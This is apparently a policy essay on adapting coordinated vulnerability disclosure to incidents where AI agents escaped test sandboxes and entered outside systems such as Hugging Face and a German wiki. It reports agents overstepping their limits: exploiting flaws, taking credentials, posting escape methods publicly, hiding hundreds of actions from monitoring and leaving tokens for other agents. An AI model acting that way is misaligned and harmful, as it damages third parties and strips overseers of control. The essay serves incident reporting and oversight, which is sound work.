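Ordinary coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) works well for the software flaw itself. In September, after a research model had gained limited internet access through a configuration error, OpenAI tested its strengthened sandbox by having teams of agents try to break out of it. The work uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February but had not recognized it as a security risk or released a new version. After OpenAI reported the flaw, they released updates and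 published a description of it.

An intrusion makes the embargo harder to justify, because an agent has already exploited the flaw. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), recommends a reasonable embargo if there is no clear evidence that the flaw is already public, and it counts active exploitation as such evidence. OpenAI's policy on flaws in other companies' software also allows publication once someone is exploiting them. Read literally, both would end the embargo as soon as an agent broke in.

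The exception for flaws that criminals are already using exists because they will go on using them, so users need to know at once. A developer, however, can stop its own agents. If it has done so, and the agents left no record of their method where strangers could find it, attackers know no more than before and the embargo still protects users. The developer has to check that both conditions hold before it asks anyone to keep quiet. Agents on the German wiki posted methods for escaping their sandboxes on pages that anyone could read, and a developer should treat a flaw described in such a place as public.

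Some security specialists would go further and drop embargoes for anything a language model finds. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on an open-source security mailing list, Lang (2026), who works at Red Hat, argues that a model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question, so maintainers should treat its discoveries as already known. Lang cites duplicate reports as evidence. Another contributor to the discussion had seen little sign of them, and had reported about a dozen flaws to one large project without anyone calling them duplicates.

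Both describe their own experience, and the rate of duplicates probably varies a lot between projects. If there is a 1% chance each day that someone hostile finds the same flaw, the chance that someone has found it is 36% after 45 days and 60% after 90. Those odds favour a shorter embargo over none, since on most days nobody hostile will have found the flaw yet.

Sometimes the company whose systems were broken into also maintains the vulnerable software. According to Mondaq's commentary, the agents entered Hugging Face with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's own data-processing systems. No other company had to prepare a patch, and no customer had to install one. In such cases, the developer can report the flaw and the intrusion in the same message, and the embargo only needs to last until the owner has fixed the flaw.

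### The intrusion

Secrecy about the intrusion itself protects nobody, since the developer can switch off the intruder. The affected party may also have its own legal deadlines, and Mondaq advises organisations hit by an agent to expect several at once. NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law, requires the organisations it covers to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

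The owner's need for detail can conflict with the embargo on the flaw. If an agent used an unpatched flaw in a common product to enter 100 companies, telling all 100 how it works would probably cause a leak. FIRST expects defenders to develop protective measures that contain nothing an attacker could use. The notice can likewise list which accounts to lock and which service to disconnect without explaining the exploit. A company that cannot protect itself without the technical details should get them if it agrees to keep them confidential until the patch is out.

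### The model's behaviour

A rule to publish once the problem is fixed sets no deadline when the problem is a model's behaviour, because there may never be a patch. A developer can retrain the model, add a monitor or tighten the sandbox and still not know whether the next model will do something similar. The developer can therefore delay publication indefinitely, even while working on a fix in good faith.

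Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, propose letting researchers describe a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) in general terms once it is fixed or a disclosure period ends. The second condition supplies the missing date. Google thinks disclosure programmes are the wrong approach to jailbreaks because solving them takes long, cross-disciplinary work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right, slow repairs are a reason to set a fixed end date.

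The case for secrecy is weaker for an agent's overreach than for a jailbreak, which anyone can paste into a chat window. OpenAI's main behavioural finding about the Hugging Face intrusion, as Fortune (2026) describes it, was that agents behaved worst when they had a possibly impossible task, a lot of time and a large reasoning budget. A criminal can do little with that finding, but a laboratory planning an evaluation can use it the same day. In October, Trajectory Labs gave an impossible task to agents it identified as a Google model, and they also attacked a real website. Trajectory had designed its test to provoke rule-breaking, so the similarity is only suggestive, but it is a reason to think such findings apply to more than one company's models.

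Disclosure of some details should still wait for a fix. In a pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which allowed agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. This kind of weakness can be fixed, and OpenAI says it has done so. Publishing the method before the fix could have helped an intruder, or a later agent with internet access, evade monitoring in the same way. The developer could disclose that monitoring failed and withhold the method until it has fixed the weakness.

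### Hugging Face under the three clocks

The clocks would have started at different times in the Hugging Face case. The clock for the flaw in the package program would have started on 5 July, when OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the program. By 8 July OpenAI had rebuilt the program, revoked the agents' credentials and notified the maker, so it would have met the 72-hour limit before any agent entered Hugging Face. At about the same time, the agents got back onto the internet through another function of the same program. That route would have needed its own report when OpenAI discovered it.

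The 72-hour period for reporting the intrusion started on 20 July, and OpenAI notified Hugging Face the same day. Agents had also entered accounts on other services. OpenAI should have notified the owner of each account within 72 hours of finding traces of that account, but it has published no dates that would show whether it did so.

The clock for the model's behaviour would have started on 5 July, when OpenAI discovered a takeover that already showed agents exceeding their limits. An authority would have received a confidential report by 8 July, three days before the intrusion. The first public account would have been due after 12 business days, on 21 July, which is when OpenAI made its announcement anyway. That would have been too late for Hugging Face. Only the confidential report could have helped, and only if somebody had acted on it within three days.

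### What CVD takes for granted

CVD assumes that the finder is independent of whoever caused the problem. A vendor takes a 90-day deadline seriously because it expects an outsider to publish on day 90. When a developer's own agent finds the flaw and breaks in, the developer would have to enforce the deadline for disclosing its own incident. It can still hold the software vendor to a deadline, but nobody can hold the developer to one unless an affected party, an evaluator or an authority also has the facts. Without an outsider who could publish, CVD's deadlines would not put the same pressure on the developer.

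Another assumption is that one vendor is responsible for fixing the problem. FIRST wrote its guidelines because the international standards on disclosure deal mainly with one researcher and one company, when disclosure often involves more parties. The guidelines cover many vendors who share a component and need the same kind of fix. An agent's intrusion is more complicated. The Hugging Face case involved at least the maker of the package program, Hugging Face, the owners of accounts on four other services, and OpenAI. Each had something different to repair, so a disclosure date that suited one could be useless to another.

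CVD also relies on flaws being reproducible. A vendor told about a faulty program can run the same input and see the same fault, but an agent may misbehave in one run and not in the next. If an agent attacks a real system in one run out of 200, a tester has a 61% chance of seeing no attack in 100 runs, and needs about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. After a repair, it also takes about 600 clean runs to be reasonably sure that the rate has fallen below one in 200.

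A failed attempt to reproduce the behaviour is weak evidence against a report. A report should give the number of runs as well as the number of failures. OpenAI's September reports lack this kind of context. The company warned that the reports described individual instances and were not evidence of how often misalignment occurs, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

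Each recognised software flaw also gets an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same one. FIRST describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, whose developers fixed it in June 2015 but did not recognise it as a vulnerability until May 2016. Companies that installed only the fixes with an identifier stayed exposed eleven months longer than those that installed every update.

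Misbehaviour by an AI model generally has no common label like the CVE identifiers used for software vulnerabilities. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), by staff at CERT/CC, considers what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers. OpenAI, which can assign identifiers for its own products, excludes model behaviour and misconfigurations, and generally does not reserve identifiers for problems on its servers. But a common label would be useful. Several laboratories' models attacked a real company because a test had used its name. If that failure had a label, another laboratory could check whether it had seen the same failure.

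Finally, CVD presumes that the research was authorised, or at least that the researcher followed the vendor's published rules, which is why vendors can promise not to sue. Hugging Face had not authorised OpenAI's agents to enter its systems, so a notice of intrusion is also an admission, and the developer's lawyers will want to read it first. The developer could keep legal review from using up the 72 hours by limiting the first notice to what the agent did and leaving questions of fault for later.

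### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI

Several groups have tried to extend CVD to AI, but mostly for the opposite situation, in which an outsider has found a flaw and wants the developer to listen. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, argued that reporting of harm from AI was ad hoc and that machine-learning models needed their own version of CVD. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, recommended adopting three practices from software security: outside evaluators would submit standard flaw reports, developers would run disclosure programmes that also coordinate flaws shared by many models, and developers would promise evaluators legal protection.

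The standard report became FLARE-AI, the form that can alert several organisations at once. While preparing it, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, only three of which allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 for a system run by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The researchers found little evidence that developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

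The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required. Reports can be sent to CERT/CC, among other recipients. Carnegie Mellon University says that CERT/CC staff and the university's AI security incident team will review the reports and arrange disclosure with the affected developers if a report warrants it.

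A developer could use much of FLARE-AI to report on its own model, sending the completed form to its competitors, CERT/CC and the incident databases. That would suit the report on the model's behaviour, but it would not help the hospital-booking firm, because the form goes to developers, coordinators and databases, not to organisations that an agent has entered. FLARE-AI does not prepare reports for regulators either, as Longpre and colleagues point out.

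Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would grade each one against a public standard, tell all affected laboratories and the relevant government bodies at the same time under a limited embargo, and then help the finder publish. The non-disclosure agreements in current bounty programmes make it unclear whether a researcher may tell a second laboratory about a jailbreak that also works on its model, and a clearinghouse would fix this. It could handle reports about agents' behaviour similarly, but grading would matter less because the seriousness of an intrusion should not decide whether a developer reports it.

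Outsiders still need a way to reach the developer after an agent's intrusion, because the affected party may be the one who notices it. The moderator of the German wiki deleted pages for weeks without knowing whom to contact. Even a specialist can fail to get a response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence that a jailbroken model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Every developer that runs agents could publish an address for people who think an agent is in their systems, and keep someone on duty to read the messages. A message with clear evidence would also make it hard for the developer to dispute the date it learned of the intrusion.

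### One evaluator and four developers

The Irregular cases raise the question of who chooses the disclosure date when several companies share a problem, which CVD has dealt with for years. FIRST's guidelines leave the date to negotiation. The parties agree on a time frame before anyone publishes, and a coordinator can mediate if they disagree. If there are several coordinators, they should choose one to lead. The guidelines don't specify a number of days or give anyone the authority to set the date if one party keeps asking for more time.

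Vendors publish together because one vendor's patch can show attackers how to exploit the same flaw in another's product. That reason hardly applied to Irregular's tests. The common fault was an internet connection that should not have existed, and once Irregular had closed it, attackers could learn nothing useful from Anthropic's account about attacking OpenAI, Meta or Google. Constantin calls the episode a story about supplier management, which is a fair description of its cause. The remaining urgent task was to warn the companies whose systems the models had entered, and that did not require a common date.

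A shared publication date could still be useful as a deadline. If it had been set 14 days after Irregular heard from Anthropic on 27 July, Google would have had to publish by 10 August, 39 days earlier than it did. Anthropic and OpenAI could still have published when they were ready, as they did on 30 July and 4 August. If all four companies had instead agreed to wait for one another, none could have published until the slowest was ready, and the public might have heard nothing until September. Early publication is also useful in itself, since OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its records.

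The evaluator is the obvious one to start the process, because only it knows which clients ran the faulty test. It could tell all of them on the same day and send the list to an authority. But it should not choose the disclosure date, because its clients pay it and Irregular showed how far it would defer to its clients. CERT/CC or the authority could set the date instead. A lead coordinator could also see when several laboratories' models had entered the same company, and put the company in touch with all of them. The first laboratory to learn of an intrusion should send its own notice without waiting for the others to check.

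FIRST also describes a limited public warning that gives a product's name and a date but no technical details. In 2016, the OpenSSL project gave its users five days' warning of an important release, which let them have staff ready. Irregular could have briefly announced in July, without naming clients or revealing methods, that a test environment had given models real internet access and that clients were checking their records. The announcement would have made it harder for a laboratory reluctant to check its records to stay silent.

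### Reaching a hundred organisations

Agents can break into systems whose owners have few or no security staff, such as a chemistry wiki run by a high school teacher. FIRST recommends that vendors keep a dedicated security address and a security page on their website, that everyone acknowledge messages, and that nobody depend on a single point of contact, but an owner like this will have done none of these things. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations, some of which must never have received such a notice before, and Anthropic could not reach one of its three affected companies before it published.

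The developer has to try several routes to reach a responsible person, such as the published security address, a telephone call, the company that hosts the site, and the national cybersecurity agency. If each route independently has a 60% chance of reaching someone responsible within a day, two routes raise the chance to 84% and three to about 94%. The developer should count as having met the notification deadline only when a person replies, or when it has tried a stated number of routes and told an authority that none worked. Otherwise an unread email to a public mailbox would count as notice.

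The workload looks manageable if discoveries arrive steadily. OpenAI sent its notices over 68 days, an average of about three every two days. But a single search of old logs might turn up 40 intrusions in an afternoon. The developer should then start by notifying owners whose compromised passwords still work or whose security holes are still open, and finish with the owners of websites that an agent only slowed down.

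A developer cannot always notify affected people individually. Agents in OpenAI's research environment took 53 images supplied by ChatGPT users and uploaded them to outside hosting sites, according to *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. OpenAI had removed the links between images and accounts to protect privacy, so it could not tell whose images they were. It asked the hosts to remove them, but some stayed online for a while. In such cases, the developer can give notice only through a public statement, which it should issue as quickly as it would have sent a private notice.

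Recipients also need a way to tell a real notice from a fraud. An unexpected email in which someone claiming to represent an AI company reports a break-in and asks for a reply looks like phishing. AI agents also sent phishing emails and posed as employees in 2026. The developer could list a telephone number and a reference code on its website, and leave links and attachments out of the first message. An authority with a copy of the notice could confirm that it is genuine.

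### Whether to name the affected party

Hugging Face announced the break-in itself, which settled for OpenAI whether to name it. In other cases, the affected party should normally decide whether it is named, because it did nothing to cause the incident and because being named could attract more attackers before it has finished repairs. It should not be able to veto publication of the incident, though. The developer can describe the party as "a company that takes hospital bookings" and send its name to the authority in confidence. If readers could guess the name from the description, the affected party can ask for changes within a couple of days.

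When an affected company is unnamed, outsiders cannot check an account of what happened to it, so the company must stay free to speak. Anthropic's bounty programme forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think such terms protect the laboratories' reputations more than the public. A developer that made an affected company sign similar terms before giving it the details would be using the company's need for help to keep it quiet. A temporary promise to keep an unpatched flaw secret is reasonable, but it should cover only the flaw.

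The name of a breached organization must be disclosed when other people need it to protect themselves. If an agent copied patients' passwords from a medical booking firm, the patients need to know which firm. Data protection law may already require the firm to tell them, and the developer's notice gives the firm the facts it needs to do so.

### What the notice should contain

Public accounts of agent incidents leave out a great deal. In Manifold Security's ledger of 59 incidents, the root cause was fully disclosed for only 24% and the exact model and version for 12%, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Manifold also found that 92% of core details about the agents' set-up, such as their instructions, were incomplete or missing.

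Those details matter mostly to people who study models. A server's owner has more immediate questions, and a private notice could answer them well without most of what Manifold counts. Manifold's figures are therefore weak evidence of whether the private notices were useful.

| Item in the notice | What the affected party can do with it |
|---|---|
| Start and end of access, with the time zone | Find the right entries in its own logs |
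| Accounts, passwords and keys the agent used | Lock or replace them |
| Files the agent read, copied, changed or left behind | Restore them and work out whom else to warn |
| Indicators, such as network addresses, file names and the agent's usernames | Search for activity the developer does not know about |
| Model, task and whether its safeguards were on | Judge what the agent was looking for and what it could do |
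| Whether access has ended, and how the developer knows | Decide whether to disconnect the system |
| Where copies of its data are now | Ask for their return or deletion |
| The flaw, or a protective measure while details are under embargo | Close the hole |
| A named person and a way to verify the notice | Check that it is genuine and ask questions |

The time zone matters because the agent entered Australia's Medicare portal when it was 19 June in Australia and 18 June in the United States. An administrator who searched only the wrong day would find nothing and might dismiss the warning.

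A developer should also give some evidence for a claim that access has ended. After shutting down one agent, it may not know whether that agent created another account or left a password on a public page where a different agent could find and use it. In the British institute's tests, for example, one laboratory's model reused a token that another laboratory's model had left exposed. The developer should state in the notice what it has and has not checked.

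The copied data are probably in the developer's logs, so the staff investigating the intrusion may read another company's confidential files. Deleting the copies immediately would protect the owner's privacy but destroy evidence. It seems better to store them securely, limit who can open them, and delete them once the owner and any authority involved have agreed.

Few developers could complete every row within 72 hours, so the first notice should mark missing information as unknown and later notices should supply it.

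### What the design would cost

Sending three notices takes more work than sending one, and a small evaluator such as Trajectory Labs has few people to do it. A shared form would help, because much of the information is the same and software could sort it by recipient. Most of that saving will be lost if each authority designs its own form. OpenAI says it is already developing ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express.

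Coordinators would also take on this work while AI is already increasing the number of reported vulnerabilities. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on that increase in July, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. CERT/CC already turns down some valid reports, so asking it to coordinate reports of misbehaving agents as well, without more money, could slow its handling of software reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reports that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who runs CISA's vulnerability coordination branch, said in April that AI companies should be better represented in the CVE Program. Companies whose agents add to the workload could reasonably contribute staff too.

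Competition may limit reports on behaviour. FIRST lists perceived competitive advantage among the reasons vendors withhold information from one another. It also cites the httpoxy flaw as an example of what happens when nobody checks whether others have the same problem. The flaw was discovered in 2001 and rediscovered several times, but a wide investigation came only in 2016, after an exploit had appeared. That investigation produced 14 CVE identifiers. A laboratory that sees its agents leaving one another messages in a package program has no commercial reason to tell its rivals to look for the same thing.

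The hardest conflict is between keeping the embargo and protecting other laboratories. Suppose agents escape through an unpatched flaw in a program that many laboratories use to supply software to their sandboxes. If the first laboratory keeps the flaw secret until a patch is ready, the others will go on testing agents in sandboxes that it knows are not secure. If it tells 20 of them, the secret is more likely to leak, which would expose every other company that uses the program. The maintainer could warn the laboratories to disconnect the program without telling them why, but a laboratory in a hurry to finish its tests might want a reason first.

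## Making developers look for incidents and report them candidly

A deadline that starts when a developer learns of an intrusion gives developers a reason not to look for intrusions. Suppose the deadline is three days and two laboratories' agents each break into an outside server on 3 March. One laboratory checks its logs every week, finds the intrusion on 10 March and must notify the server's owner by 13 March. It has spent money on the search and now faces the consequences of what it found. The other laboratory never checks its logs, so its deadline never starts and it breaks no rule.

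*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that if a company has to report only what a risk assessment turns up, and no law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. Companies that volunteer information also attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Congressman Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity after discovering it, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The bill would have the same weakness unless developers also had to look for such activity.

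### What two searches cost and found

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and identified its three incidents within two days of starting, which suggests that searching can be quick. According to Mondaq, only six runs were affected, or about one in 23,500, and four of those involved the same organisation. Spot checks would probably have missed them. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 10,000 a 36% chance. An automatic search for a particular sign, such as internet traffic from a test that should have none, can cover every run.

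A search also finds only incidents within its scope. Anthropic's review, which began on 23 July, covered its cybersecurity evaluations. By then, a model had filed a visa application on a live government website and sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September.

OpenAI's search of roughly 50 petabytes is far larger. If the company spent its reported $500,000 a day for the 68 days between its notice to Hugging Face and 26 September, the total was about $34 million, or $340,000 for each of the 100 organisations it had notified by then. A small evaluator could not afford this. But some of the expense probably comes from searching months of old data at once, which a laboratory could avoid by checking each run as it finished.

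### Keeping logs and reading them

In their voluntary October guidance, the US agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and reconstruct what their agents did. According to Hoefer, the agencies also call for an analysis of root causes and stronger controls before a system resumes operation. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. Protection against tampering matters because the intruding agent may be able to reach the logs. OpenAI's agents, for example, had a way to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

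A duty to review logs needs its own deadline, because keeping logs achieves little if nobody reads them. The record of Anthropic's earliest incident existed for about three months before anyone searched it. If a laboratory had to check every agent's run automatically within 14 days and then had three days to give notice, the firm in the hospital-booking example would have heard by 20 March instead of 24 April, provided the check worked. An auditor could test the check by planting traces of a simulated intrusion in the logs and timing how long the laboratory takes to find them.

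The companies that signed the White House accord have promised something similar. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) lists controls to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access, and an internal team to ensure monitoring and detection work. But the accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out. So the public might never hear if an auditor found that a laboratory's monitor had missed every planted intrusion.

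### When a developer should have known

Some laws count a deadline from the date an organisation should have known of an incident, even if it did not. Under the US health-privacy rules known as HIPAA, a hospital counts as discovering a breach on the first day it knows of it, or would have known of it with reasonable diligence. American courts also treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. That doctrine would cover a manager who ordered staff not to open the logs, but probably not one who never paid for monitoring, whereas the HIPAA standard could cover both.

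In the hospital-booking example, a monitor raised an alert on 5 March that nobody read. If a 72-hour deadline ran from 6 March, by which time a diligent laboratory would have read the alert, it would have expired on 9 March. The engineer found the traces on 14 April, so the laboratory would already have been 36 days late when it discovered the intrusion. Reporting it would mean admitting a violation, so the laboratory might decide to say nothing.

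A better rule would treat late notice and unread alerts as separate failures. The deadline for notice would run from the day the developer actually learned of the intrusion. Failing to read alerts would breach the duty to review logs and carry its own penalty, which could be small for a laboratory that found and reported the old intrusion itself and much larger if an outsider exposed it.

### Investigators from outside

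An authority that receives a report still has to check whether it is complete. According to Arnold and Llerena, existing US state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. A report limited to these details would leave out how OpenAI detected the Hugging Face intrusion, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, and what safeguards it would add before restarting its tests. Arnold and Llerena therefore want authorities to have investigative powers.

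GovAI recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU does not require such investigations. An independent investigator could have examined the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company left out of the review by METR and Redwood Research.

CSET has proposed a safety board to analyse the root causes of significant AI incidents. The obvious model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no regulatory power. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, report that separating investigation from regulation has made investigations more collaborative, and that companies take part partly to gain access to the information. An AI board would likewise attract a laboratory that wanted to know how a competitor's agents had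 escaped.

Evaluators could have their own duty to report. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which registered outside evaluators would tell the Department of Commerce about any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An intrusion that had already ended probably would not count as imminent. A simpler duty, to report any unauthorised access during a test, would have required Irregular to tell an authority about all four laboratories in July.

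### Tracing an agent to its developer

A developer has less reason to avoid looking for incidents if the affected party can identify the developer anyway. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to link an agent's activity to the company responsible. One method is to attach a cryptographic signature to every request that leaves a laboratory's network. The signature would contain a code for the run, and a website owner could check the signature against the laboratory's published key. If the requests to the German wiki had been signed this way, its moderator would have known whom to contact in June.

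The network equipment should add the signature, because an agent that controlled its own signature could remove it. An agent that escaped through an unexpected route would still send unsigned traffic, so the signature would work better for agents that misuse permitted internet access than for agents that actually break out.

It would also have missed most of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package from PyPI. According to Mondaq, those systems downloaded the package during routine operation, so Anthropic's model neither contacted them first nor had any indication that they existed. To trace that package, the registry would have had to record that the account belonged to an AI agent. Attribution also depends on the affected party keeping records and noticing something odd, and two of the three affected organisations in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing.

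### How far anti-hacking law reaches

Developers also have to worry that a candid report will be used against them. It may describe what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer notes that these details would help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. A lawyer suing OpenAI, for example, would probably quote its admission that it could have responded earlier.

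The risk of prosecution for the intrusion itself looks fairly low. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the basic UK offence has a similar requirement. If an agent enters a server that no employee wanted it to enter, prosecutors would struggle to identify anyone with the necessary intent. They would have a stronger case if staff realised that the agent was inside someone else's system and left it running. No court has settled how the law applies in either situation.

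Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, has said the group will work with the Justice Department and other agencies to apply existing criminal and civil laws to developers. Legal experts caution that this will be difficult because anti-hacking and product liability laws were not written with AI models in mind, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*.

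An affected company can sue for negligence without proving intent, but it must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused its loss. Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove this when only a few laboratories have the evidence about design, training and safety choices. It proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. A developer would then have less to lose by admitting mistakes, because victims would no longer need to prove them, but more to lose by admitting that the intrusion happened at all.

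### Penalties for not reporting

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including a failure to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU AI Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for answering a formal request with incorrect or misleading information. None of these penalties applies to an incident outside the law's definition, and most of the 2026 intrusions probably fell outside the definitions in the US state laws.

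Even for a reportable incident, the American fines may be too small to change a developer's decision. The invented laboratory in the earlier example would lose $4 million by disclosing an intrusion now and $12 million if someone exposed it later, with a 10% chance of exposure. A $1 million fine would raise the expected cost of silence from $1.2 million to $1.3 million, still less than the $4 million cost of disclosure. The fine would have to exceed $28 million to make disclosure cheaper. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $30 billion in revenue would be $900 million, though the Commission may never impose it.

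### The conviction of Uber's security chief

In November 2016 two hackers told Uber that they had copied its data, including records of about 57 million riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Joe Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, had testified to it ten days before. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through Uber's programme for rewarding researchers who report flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber told the public about the breach a year later, under a new chief executive.

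In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Uber avoided prosecution by cooperating, and prosecutors gave it credit for the new management's decision to disclose.

Sullivan's crime was concealing the breach. Prosecutors did not charge him with letting the hackers in, and an executive who had promptly reported the same breach would have faced far less legal risk. The case therefore gives managers a personal reason to report, which a fine on the company does not.

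It may not apply to an agent's intrusion, however. To convict someone of concealing a felony, prosecutors must prove that somebody committed one, and an intrusion that no human intended may not qualify. They must also prove an active step to conceal it, so silence alone is not enough. Obstruction requires an official proceeding, and there may be more of those in future. Shorouk News reports that the FTC has prepared for legal action against AI companies over product safety. A manager who hid an intrusion from an FTC inquiry would be much closer to Sullivan's position.

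### What other industries' reporting systems achieved

Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine US fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems try both to learn from accidents and to punish those responsible, because the two aims call for opposite designs. People explain their mistakes more freely to an authority that cannot fine them, but such an authority has little power over a company that refuses to report. Several industries run separate systems for the two purposes.

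The best-known voluntary reporting system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs it on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

| System | Who reports | Protection or pressure | Result |
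|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS, aviation | Individual staff, voluntarily | No names, and little risk of FAA enforcement | More than 2 million reports since 1975, some with information unavailable elsewhere |
| C3RS, rail | Staff of companies that join, voluntarily | Modelled on ASRS and also run by NASA | 23 of 800 railway companies took part |
| MedWatch, medical products | Mainly device manufacturers, by law | Legal duty | Manufacturers' mandatory reports make up about 90% of the database |
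| Data breach reports to state attorneys general | Companies, by law | Legal duty and possible enforcement | 10.1% fewer complaints of identity theft |

Only the last row measures harm. Its figure comes from research by Aniket Kesari, which suggests that firms may have become more careful because an attorney general would hear about their breaches. Kesari also found that some state laws exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report thefts in which the hackers had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. The number of reports ASRS receives is evidence of trust, but it does not show how many crashes the reports prevented, and flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons.

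Legal protection seems to affect whether people report incidents. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. But the physicians were only stating what they intended to do, and they had an interest in giving that answer. Another study estimated that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, for which nobody is usually to blame.

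### Whether aviation's system would suit AI developers

The rail system copied much of ASRS, including NASA's involvement, but most rail companies did not join. Some that did join left because they thought it was ineffective. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in the design of ASRS, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in AI. Wei and Heim also doubt that AI developers would share the technical details that make a report useful, because developers closely guard information about their models and training data.

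Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. A pilot's report is hard to trace once the name is removed, because there are many thousands of pilots. If four or five laboratories run advanced hacking evaluations, a reader has at least a one-in-five chance of guessing which one sent a report, and any detail about the model will improve the odds.

Individual employees would be more like the pilots who report to ASRS than the laboratories are. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring had no comparable system to report to. A confidential channel for staff could have let them take their concern outside the company, although an engineer who was one of only three people aware of a problem would hesitate to use it for fear of being identified.

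The protection pilots receive is also narrower than it sounds. The FAA waives a penalty only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and the pilot reported it within ten days of when they became aware of it or should have. Even then, the FAA can record that the pilot broke the rules. Accidents must be reported to the NTSB. By analogy, a confidential voluntary system would suit a sandbox escape that reached no one else's systems, while the Hugging Face intrusion would need a mandatory report and an investigator.

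An industry proposal called SAFE would apply something like aviation's near-miss reporting to AI agents. More than 120 organisations support it, and it asks them to preserve evidence, notify affected parties and publish findings without names. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* objects that SAFE lacks the immunity that makes people tell the truth to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). SAFE could still help companies agree on what evidence to keep, which requires less trust than admitting their mistakes.

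### Safe harbours and the case against them

A safe harbour is a promise that a candid report will not be used against the person who makes it, or will reduce the penalty. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and honest reports. It would also require developers to plan fixes for the failures they report, and have someone check that the fixes were made. Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, gave the main argument for a safe harbour when he told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities for fear that a report would automatically bring punishment or an unwarranted shutdown.

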